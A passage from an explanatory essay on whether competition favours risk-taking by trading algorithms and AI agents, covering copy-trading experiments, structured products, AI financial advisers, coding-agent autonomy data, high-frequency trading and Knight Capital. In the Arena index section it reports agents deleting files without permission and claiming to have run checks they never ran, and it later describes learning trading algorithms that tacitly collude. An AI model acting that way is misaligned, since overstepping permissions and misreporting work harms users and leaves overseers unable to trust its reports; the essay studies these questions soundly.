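The copiers ended up taking less risk than they had apparently intended, because the top earner switched to B in the second round. As a result, at most 21 of the 48 students with a copy button (44%) ended up with D, slightly below the figure for the ranking alone. This group also earned more on average than either of the other groups. Copying a trader with a bold record makes the copier's portfolio bolder only if the trader keeps taking risks, and AI agents do not always keep their habits either.

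On real platforms, a few traders can have a large influence. In May 2018, only about 1.2% of the 193,701 ranked users on eToro had anyone copying them. The most popular 5% of these copied traders, about 120 people, accounted for 93% of all copying relationships. Liu and others found in 2014 that copied trades made a profit more often than ordinary trades, but gained less when they succeeded and lost more when they failed. Selling insurance against market crashes produces a similar pattern.

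Some platforms give each trader a risk score. Apesteguia and colleagues think these scores help but doubt they solve the problem, because among hundreds of thousands of traders, the boldest in each risk category will probably still lead its ranking. They suggest advising customers to copy several traders who invest in different things.

### Highlighting the best or the worst trader

Information about other people can also make investors more careful. In *Peer Effects and Risk Sharing in Experimental Asset Markets*, Baghestanian, Gortner and van der Weele (2014) set up 20 markets, nearly all with ten traders. Traders could hold shares in an ice cream maker, which paid 100 in hot weather and nothing in cold, or in a glove maker, which did the reverse. Hot and cold weather were equally likely.

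Each trader began every round with 500 in cash and ten shares of one kind. A trader who kept ten ice cream shares would finish with 1,500 in hot weather and 500 in cold, while one who swapped five of them for glove shares at equal prices would have 1,000 in either case. The researchers measured risk as the difference between the numbers of ice cream and glove shares a trader held at the end of a round, so the first trader scores 10 and the second scores 0.

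The experiment had four versions of the market. In one, traders saw only their own portfolio. In another, they also saw the portfolios of four other traders, updated as they traded. The remaining two added a ranking by earnings after each round. One of these gave a symbolic star to the highest earner in each group of five, and the other gave it to the lowest.

By the tenth and last round, traders who saw others' portfolios had an average risk score of 2.96, compared with 4.60 for those who saw only their own. Risk was lowest on average when a star marked the lowest earner. When the star marked the highest earner, traders took about as much risk as those who saw only their own portfolios.

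The evidence is weaker than these averages suggest, because each version had only five markets. A test on market averages from the last five rounds found no significant difference among the four versions. A comparison of just two versions did find that traders took significantly less risk when the star marked the lowest earner than when they saw only their own portfolio. Traders also took more risk when the star marked the highest earner, but that increase depended on a jump in the final round and was not significant without it.

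Two differences in design may explain why information reduced risk here but increased it in the copy-trading experiment. First, the ice cream and glove shares had the same average payoff, so traders gained nothing on average by taking more risk, whereas D in the copy-trading experiment had a higher average payoff than the safe asset. Second, traders here saw what each portfolio would pay in both kinds of weather, so the possible loss was as visible as the possible gain, whereas the Heidelberg students in the copy-trading experiment saw a list of past profits with the winners at the top.

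A trading app that showed only its best agents would resemble the Heidelberg list. If it instead showed how much each agent would lose in a crash, it would be closer to the other experiment, and the same customers might choose more cautious agents.

### Products sold by their headline return

Banks have long sold products that make the possible gain more visible than the possible loss. A structured product is an investment whose payout follows a formula, for example one based on a share index. Suppose such a product pays 8% if the index does not fall over a year, which has a 70% probability. If the index falls, the customer bears the loss, which averages 13%. The average return is 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 13 = 1.7%, less than a deposit that pays 2%, but the bank can advertise the 8%.

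In *Catering to Investors Through Security Design*, Célérier and Vallée (2017) analyzed the payout formulas of 55,000 structured products that banks sold to European households from 2002 to 2010. As market interest rates fell, the products' headline rates (the returns they pay in the best case) did not, while the products became more complex and risky ones became more common. Products with higher headline rates tended to be riskier and more complex, and appeared to earn the banks more profit. Célérier and Vallée concluded that banks were catering to customers who wanted high yields.

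Specialized exchange-traded funds, which hold shares connected with a fashionable theme, show a similar pattern. Ben-David, Franzoni and colleagues (2023) found in *Competition for Attention in the ETF Space* that these funds lost about 30% over their first five years after adjusting for risk. High fees did not explain the loss. Providers tended to launch the funds when the shares were already overpriced, and customers seemed to expect recent gains to continue.

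These studies show that sellers can profit by offering what looks like a high return, and that the products they design to do this are often risky. They do not show that customers wanted the risk. Someone who buys a product for its 8% headline rate may not have understood the formula, and someone who buys a fund of fashionable shares may think it is a safe way to earn a high return. Whether customers wanted the risk makes little difference to the market's average risk, since the money moves to the riskier product either way. It does affect which remedy would work, because clearer information would change the choices of customers who misjudge the risk but not of those who want it.

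### Preferences among language-model advisers

Customers may also choose an AI adviser for its manner. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi and colleagues (2025) had 64 people discuss investments with language-model advisers that had different personalities. Participants preferred the extroverted advisers, were more satisfied with them and felt more emotional trust in them, even though those advisers gave worse advice.

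The AI advisers were often as good as human advisers at finding out what a person wanted, but struggled when the person's wishes conflicted. When an adviser misunderstood what someone wanted, its advice had little effect or steered them toward unsuitable investments. Participants seemed not to notice how good or bad the advice was.

The study does not show that users prefer bolder agents, because an extroverted adviser does not necessarily recommend risky investments. It does cast doubt on the assumption that customers will leave an agent that suits them badly, which the case for matching relies on. It also suggests that developers could attract customers by making an adviser more extroverted, without improving its advice or changing how risky that advice is.

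The participants judged their advisers soon after talking to them, before any investment could have gained or lost money. Customers who use an agent for a year might learn more from its results, though a year's returns also depend a lot on luck.

### Letting coding agents work without approval

Outside finance, the best data on how much freedom users give their agents come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asks for approval before each action by default, but users can let it act without asking. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions.

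Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.) Anthropic suggests that new users check each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and intervene when something goes wrong.

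A user can give an agent more freedom without accepting more risk if the agent has become more reliable. Suppose a new user lets an agent work without approval in 200 of 1,000 sessions, and it makes a serious mistake in 4% of those 200, or eight sessions. If a better version makes serious mistakes in only 1% of unapproved sessions, and the user now lets it work without approval in 400 of 1,000, the number of unapproved sessions with a serious mistake falls to four.

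Results from Anthropic's own staff fit this explanation. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But better models may not be the whole reason. Among all users, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. They grew steadily, without jumping at each model release, which suggests that users were also gaining trust or trying more ambitious tasks.

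The rise in automatic approval could have occurred without any user changing their habits. Suppose 20% of new users always let Claude work without approval and the rest never do. If the first group is about 2.7 times as likely as the second to reach 750 sessions, it will make up 40% of the users who get that far. Following the same users over time would show how much of the rise comes from users becoming more trusting and how much from cautious users leaving.

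Most of the agents' actions were also low in risk. Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million actions by agents that outside developers had built on its models. About 80% of the actions came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as limited permissions, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. In one group of actions, agents traded cryptocurrency with little human direction, but Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real.

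All of these users had already chosen Claude, so the data show how much freedom people give an agent once they have it, but not whether they would have preferred a bolder or more cautious one.

### Arena's index of agent behavior

Arena runs a website where people try out AI models and vote on their answers, so it can compare agents from several developers. Its Alignment Index, published on 8 October 2026, compares 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions with real users. It covers failures such as an agent deleting files without permission or claiming to have run checks it never ran. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models, and newer generations did better than older ones.

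If users move to newer models, they will tend to get agents that overstep less. This would make agents' behavior safer on average, but it would not show that users prefer caution, because they may switch to newer models for their greater capability. An agent may also delete files because it misunderstood the request, so a deletion is weak evidence that the agent is willing to take risks.

The index measures how agents behave, not which agents users choose. Arena is unusually well placed to connect the two because it also collects votes. It could check whether people rate an agent lower after it deletes a file without asking, or higher because it finished sooner. In February, Arena launched Max, a service that uses more than five million votes to send each request to the model it rates most capable for that request. If users voted for agents that saved time by skipping checks, a service like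 this would give those agents more work, even though nobody had asked for a bolder agent.

### An experiment on switching between agents

Nobody has yet published data on customers switching between AI agents that differ in risk but are otherwise alike. A broker could collect such data by offering two kinds of agent that have the same model, strategy, fee and manner but differ in risk. In the earlier example of an asset with an excess return of 5% and a volatility of 20%, agents with exposures of 0.5 and 2 have the same Sharpe ratio and long-run growth, so a customer who cared only about long-run growth would have no reason to prefer either.

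The broker would run 100 cautious copies and 100 bold ones, each with a different set of assets, so that some of each kind did well every month. It would assign each customer to a copy at random and, every month for a year, let them switch, add money or withdraw it.

Each customer would see the real results of ten randomly chosen copies. Similar customers would then see different winners, so the researchers could measure how customers respond when a bold agent happens to come first. The broker would also randomly assign each customer to one of four versions of the app.

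| What the app shows | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Each agent's level of risk, but no results | Whether customers want more or less risk |
| Level of risk and a ranking by return | Whether past winners draw customers to bold agents |
| Level of risk and a ranking by Sharpe ratio | Whether adjusting for risk removes that effect |
| Level of risk, a ranking by return and each agent's deepest drawdown | Whether seeing losses removes it |

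The main result would be how much money customers moved to or from the bold agents through switches, deposits and withdrawals, excluding trading gains and losses. If customers moved to bold agents only when they saw the ranking by return, they would be responding to past returns. If they did so without seeing any results, they would have wanted more risk from the start. If most kept the agent they began with, the broker's choice of default would matter more than past returns or customers' appetite for risk.

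The broker would need about 1,600 customers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points between two versions when about half of customers choose the bold agent. The total of roughly 6,300 is about 3% of Robinhood customers with agent accounts. The broker would have to repeat the experiment in a different market, because customers who have just lived through a crash may choose differently from those who have seen only rising prices.

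A software company could run a similar test with one coding model and two sets of instructions. One version would ask before deleting data or changing a live system, and the other would go ahead without asking. Both would work on copies of the company's systems, so mistakes would do no lasting harm. The bolder version would usually finish sooner, so programmers might choose it for its speed. A third version could take the same risks as the bold one but deliver its work no sooner than the cautious one. If programmers preferred the fast, bold agent to the cautious agent, but had no preference between the slow, bold agent and the cautious agent, they would be choosing speed and accepting the risk.

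## Which trading algorithms survived

Firms have used algorithms to trade against each other for about two decades, mostly with their own money. *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) cites company filings showing that Virtu, one of the largest of these firms, earned at least 95% of its trading revenue from its own account. Gains and losses largely determine which of these firms grow, because they do not depend on customers who choose from a ranking.

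### Two meanings of aggressive trading

On an exchange, a trader can post an offer and wait for someone to accept it, or accept an offer that someone else has posted. Traders call posting passive and accepting aggressive, but these terms don't refer to how much risk the trader takes.

Evidence that aggressive trading algorithms do well does not show that algorithms that take more risk do well. An aggressive algorithm accepts existing offers, while a passive one posts its own and waits. Suppose an aggressive algorithm accepts an offer of 100 shares at $50, sells them ten seconds later, and repeats this 1,000 times a day. It trades $10 million a day but never holds more than $5,000 of shares. Suppose a passive algorithm posts an offer to buy $1 million of shares and, once someone accepts, keeps them for a month. If the price suddenly falls by 10%, the aggressive algorithm loses at most $500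 and the passive one loses $100,000.

### What high-frequency traders earned

Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko (2014), in *Risk and Return in High Frequency Trading*, studied both kinds of algorithm using confidential US records of trades in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. They found 85 high-frequency traders active between August 2010 and August 2012, defined as firms that traded very often and held few contracts at any time. They called a firm aggressive if it accepted other traders' offers in more than 60% of its trading, passive if it did so in less than 20%, and mixed otherwise.

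| | Aggressive | Mixed | Passive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 18 | 39 | 28 |
| Average return per year | 91% | 27% | 23% |
| Median return per year | 47% | 23% | 15% |
| Volatility, all firms' returns pooled | 28% | 11% | 9% |
| Average Sharpe ratio | 4.3 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| Median range of positions during a day, as a share of the day's trading | 7.3% | 4.0% | 2.2% |

Aggressive firms had the highest returns, but passive firms had the highest average Sharpe ratio. All three groups earned extremely high returns for the risk they took. If returns follow a bell curve, a firm with a Sharpe ratio of 4.3 loses money on about 39% of days and in 11% of months, but almost never over a whole year. The S&P 500, with a Sharpe ratio of about 0.3, would do worse than cash in about 38% of years.

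These figures somewhat overstate how well the firms did. They leave out the cost of staff and computers, and they cover only firms that traded for at least three months, which excludes those that failed sooner.

Aggressive firms' share of all trading also rose over the two years, from 15% to 23%, while mixed firms' share fell from 30% to 25%. Competition therefore seems to have favored accepting offers over posting them. Aggressive firms' returns were about three times as volatile as passive firms', so the average risk in the industry may have risen a little. But the median aggressive firm ended the day with a position equal to only 0.4% of the contracts it had traded. The data can't show how firms with large positions fared, because Baron and colleagues' definition of a high-frequency trader excluded them.

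Aggressive trading can probably become only so common, because someone has to post the offers that aggressive firms accept. In August 2010, aggressive firms made about 44% of their short-term profits at the expense of mixed and passive high-frequency traders. If those traders left, the aggressive firms would have to make that money elsewhere.

New aggressive firms lost money on average in their first month, and on each day of that month they were 1.9 percentage points more likely to leave the market than established firms. Over 21 trading days, that adds up to about a one-in-three chance of leaving. New passive firms had no clear disadvantage. Established aggressive firms may have done better because of experience, but Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko (2012) pointed out in *The Trading Profits of High Frequency Traders* that selection could also explain the difference, because the unprofitable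 firms had already left.

### Speed and the size of positions

Speed explains much of the difference between firms. *Risk and return in high-frequency trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2019) found that the best-performing firms reacted faster than their rivals. The paper's 2017 draft gives figures for 16 firms that traded 25 large Swedish stocks from 2010 to 2014. With other traits held constant, firms outside the five fastest made about 10,900 kronor a day, those in the top five made about 26,300, and the fastest made about 51,000.

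Speed helped a firm mainly when it was faster than its rivals. The fastest firm's reaction time fell from about 62 to 10 millionths of a second over the five years, but the average firm's daily revenue showed no clear trend. The fastest firms made more money than others because they reached more of the profitable trades first, though they made no more per krona traded. They also had higher Sharpe ratios.

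Two upgrades at the Stockholm exchange give some evidence that speed caused these profits. The exchange began selling faster connections in March 2011 and again in September 2012, which let some firms overtake others in speed. Average revenue rose from about 9,500 kronor a day to 52,800 for the three firms that moved up the speed ranking, and from 31,600 to 32,800 for the four that moved down. The difference is large, but seven firms is a very small sample.

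The Swedish data include measures of both kinds of aggressiveness, accepting more offers and holding larger positions. Firms that accepted more offers did not have significantly different revenue or Sharpe ratios, other things equal. But a firm whose largest position of the day, relative to its trading volume, was one standard deviation higher made about 21,000 kronor less a day and had a Sharpe ratio 3.7 lower. The measure itself may explain part of this link, because a firm that finds more trades has a higher volume, which makes its positions look smaller. Firms with larger positions at the end of the day had slightly higher Sharpe ratios, so the evidence does not consistently favor smaller positions.

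These differences between firms lasted, as they must for selection to favor some firms over others. A firm whose Sharpe ratio was one standard deviation above average in one month was typically 0.76 standard deviations above average in the next. Mutual funds' returns show little such persistence.

A rough calculation suggests why a greater appetite for risk would not have helped these firms much. The Kelly fraction, the leverage beyond which more risk slows growth, equals the Sharpe ratio divided by volatility. A firm that earns 22% a year with a Sharpe ratio of 4.3, the medians in the US data, has a volatility of about 5%, so its Kelly fraction is about 84. The futures exchange required a deposit of roughly a tenth of a contract's value, which would have limited leverage to about 10, far below that level. The firms stayed small because the number of profitable trades was limited, and a bolder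 firm would not have found more of them. The market selected for high returns relative to risk, which came from speed and skill.

But this calculation assumes that a firm's past volatility captures its risk, and a software error can make that assumption badly wrong.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital traded for itself and for customers, and handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, it lost more than $460 million because of an error in its own software, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

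The error was in a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The program still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter to detect when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012, Knight added new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that was about to start. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on an old function called Power Peg. A technician copied the code to only seven of Knight's eight servers, and nobody checked. When the market opened on 1 August, the switch turned on Power Peg on the eighth server. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders long after it had bought or sold enough.

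In 45 minutes, Knight's trading software turned 212 customer orders into four million trades in 154 stocks. This left Knight with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and $3.15 billion of unwanted short positions.

Knight could have stopped this earlier. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but nobody acted on them. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit did not stop the orders, and the final total was more than 3,000 times the limit. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case (SEC, 2013). Its parent company combined with a rival, GETCO, in July 2013.

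Judged only by its positions that morning, Knight would have looked extraordinarily bold, but nobody there had decided to take the risk. Its track record could not have revealed the danger, because the old function did nothing until Knight changed its software. A cautious firm with the same controls could have failed in the same way. Knight's loss therefore shows that competition can punish poor controls, but it is not evidence that competition removes firms with a large appetite for risk.

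Knight's error may be the event in this market most relevant to coding agents, because companies now use such agents to copy new code to their servers. A long series of successful updates does not show that the next one is safe.

### Why market makers widen their prices

Market makers post prices at which they will buy and sell. They lose money when someone sees news before they do and trades at their outdated price, called a stale quote. They protect themselves against this problem, known as adverse selection, by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices.

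Suppose a share will turn out to be worth $101 or $99, with equal probability. One trader in ten knows which it will be, and the others buy or sell at random. If the share is worth $101, 55% of orders will be to buy (the 10% from informed traders plus half of the other 90%). If it is worth $99, 45% of orders will be to buy. An order to buy therefore raises the chance of $101 to 55%, and the share's expected value to 0.55 × 101 + 0.45 × 99 = $100.10. A market maker must charge at least that much to avoid losing money on average. If three traders in ten were informed, it would have to charge at least $100.30.

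A bolder market maker might offer the share at $100.05. At first it would win every order from rivals who charge $100.10, but it would lose an average of 5 cents a share, and the losses would eventually ruin it. A market maker that charged $100.20 would be safer but would get no orders while its rivals charged less. Competition in this market therefore leaves firms charging close to the break-even price of $100.10.

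A firm that can withdraw a stale quote before anyone accepts it meets fewer informed traders, so it can safely offer better prices. A slow firm that copied those prices would take much more risk. In the Swedish data, the five fastest firms made about 0.005 percentage points more than other firms on the offers they posted, measured ten seconds after each trade, while the slower firms roughly broke even.

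### Algorithms that learn to make markets

Algorithms can learn to cope with adverse selection without being programmed with this theory. Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, simulated market makers that used Q-learning. A Q-learning algorithm estimates how much each price earns, usually chooses the price with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries another.

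The algorithms adapted to informed traders, but they charged more than the competitive price. Their markup was larger when individual trades were a noisier guide to a price's true average profit. It was also larger when there were no informed traders, the opposite of what theory predicts for perfectly rational market makers. Colliard and colleagues attribute this to the algorithms learning less well in those conditions.

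An unlucky start can have a lasting effect on this kind of learning. Suppose a low price would earn 1 cent a share on average, but the first few trades at that price happen to lose money. The algorithm's estimate for the low price falls, so it mostly charges a higher price and seldom makes the low-price trades that would correct the estimate. If the high price does well at first by luck, the algorithm keeps using it, and further trades correct the estimate.

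In an earlier version of *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, the extra margin shrank as the number of algorithms grew, but it did not disappear. Algorithms with other designs may behave differently. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making*, Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2025) gave competing market makers different goals, such as maximizing their own profit or minimizing an opponent's, and described the result as competition without collusion.

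### Traders that learn to hold back

Learning algorithms can also become less aggressive when they trade on private information. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated several informed traders that learned by trial and error in the same market. Without communicating or being told to cooperate, the algorithms learned to place smaller orders than competing traders normally would, which earned all of them higher profits.

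The earlier example of two traders shows why holding back is more profitable. Both know that a share is worth $12 more than its price, and every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by $1.

| Shares bought (first trader, second trader) | Profits (first trader, second trader) |
|---|---|
| 4,000, 4,000 | $16,000, $16,000 |
| 3,000, 3,000 | $18,000, $18,000 |
| 4,500, 3,000 | $20,250, $13,500 |

If two rational traders meet only once, each buys 4,000 shares. Both would earn more if each bought 3,000, but either could then raise its profit to $20,250 by buying 4,500, at the other's expense. Dou and colleagues found two ways in which algorithms can hold back from the larger purchase.

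In the punishment mechanism, algorithms respond to a rival's large order by trading more. Suppose two traders each buy 3,000 shares a day until one buys 4,500, and then both buy 4,000 for the next two days. The trader who bought 4,500 gains $2,250 on the first day but loses $2,000 on each of the next two, so continuing to buy 3,000 is more profitable.

The traders see only the price, not each other's orders, so punishment works only if they can tell from the price who broke the pattern. An order of 4,500 shares instead of 3,000 raises the price by an extra $1.50. That increase is easy to notice if other people's trades typically move the price by 25 cents, but not if they move it by $5. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) reviews these results and adds that punishment arises only when prices are not too efficient and the informed traders' advantage is not too large.

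The other mechanism, biased learning, needs no punishment. Goldstein links it to noisy markets and calls it "artificial stupidity". If random trades typically move the price by $5, they change the profit on 4,000 shares by $20,000 and on 3,000 shares by only $15,000. Large orders therefore produce worse losses when the algorithm is unlucky. After a few such losses, it may stop placing them and never learn that they would have been profitable. If every algorithm learns this way, they all trade less, and each benefits from the others' mistake.

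In both cases, the algorithms end up placing smaller orders, even though they aim to maximize profit and are not risk-averse. This counts against a simple link from competition to risk-taking, because agents that learned to maximize profit in the same market became less aggressive.

However, selection would affect the two mechanisms differently. Suppose a firm introduces a bolder algorithm that buys 4,500 shares against a rival that buys 3,000. If the rival holds back only because of biased learning, it does not retaliate, so the bolder algorithm keeps earning $20,250 a day and its firm grows faster. Other firms then have a reason to copy it, and the restraint disappears. If the rival instead punishes large orders, the bolder algorithm's advantage lasts one day. Caution that comes from biased learning may therefore survive only until developers notice it.

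Whether algorithms trade cautiously also depends on who else is trading. The same researchers later ran simulations with trend followers, and in these the algorithms bought heavily when good news arrived.

*Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (Brown, 2025) disputes the word "collusion", arguing that collusion requires a secret agreement and these algorithms have none. The objection matters for the law, but other investors are worse off either way, because prices contain less information and trading costs more.

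Researchers can test for punishment by forcing one algorithm to break the pattern and watching how the others respond. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) cites a study in which Seredyński and Tsaousoglou did this in simulated electricity markets. In some of the markets, the other algorithms bid more aggressively for a while and then returned to the old pattern. Nobody has yet shown that real trading algorithms do the same, partly because researchers lack the data. Language-model agents already have habits from training, so they may also behave differently from Q-learning algorithms, which start with no experience.

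### From trading firms to agents sold to the public

The algorithms of high-frequency trading firms most resemble AI agents that a company runs for itself. In both cases, the owner bears the losses from mistakes, so it has a reason to measure risk carefully. The owner can also keep improving the same system for years, as the long-lasting differences between trading firms suggest. If a large trading firm replaced its algorithms with language-model agents, competition would probably still favor agents that earn a high return for the risk they take.

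Agents sold to the public compete for customers, who may prefer riskier agents if they choose by past returns. The developers earn fees while the customers bear the losses. If the 85 futures traders had competed for such customers, the aggressive firms would probably have ranked highest, although the passive ones had a higher average Sharpe ratio. Retail agents also cannot match the speed that was the main source of the trading firms' success. A language model takes seconds to decide on a trade, while the fastest firm in the Swedish data reacted in millionths of a second. Without that speed, a retail agent has fewer ways to increase its return besides taking more risk.
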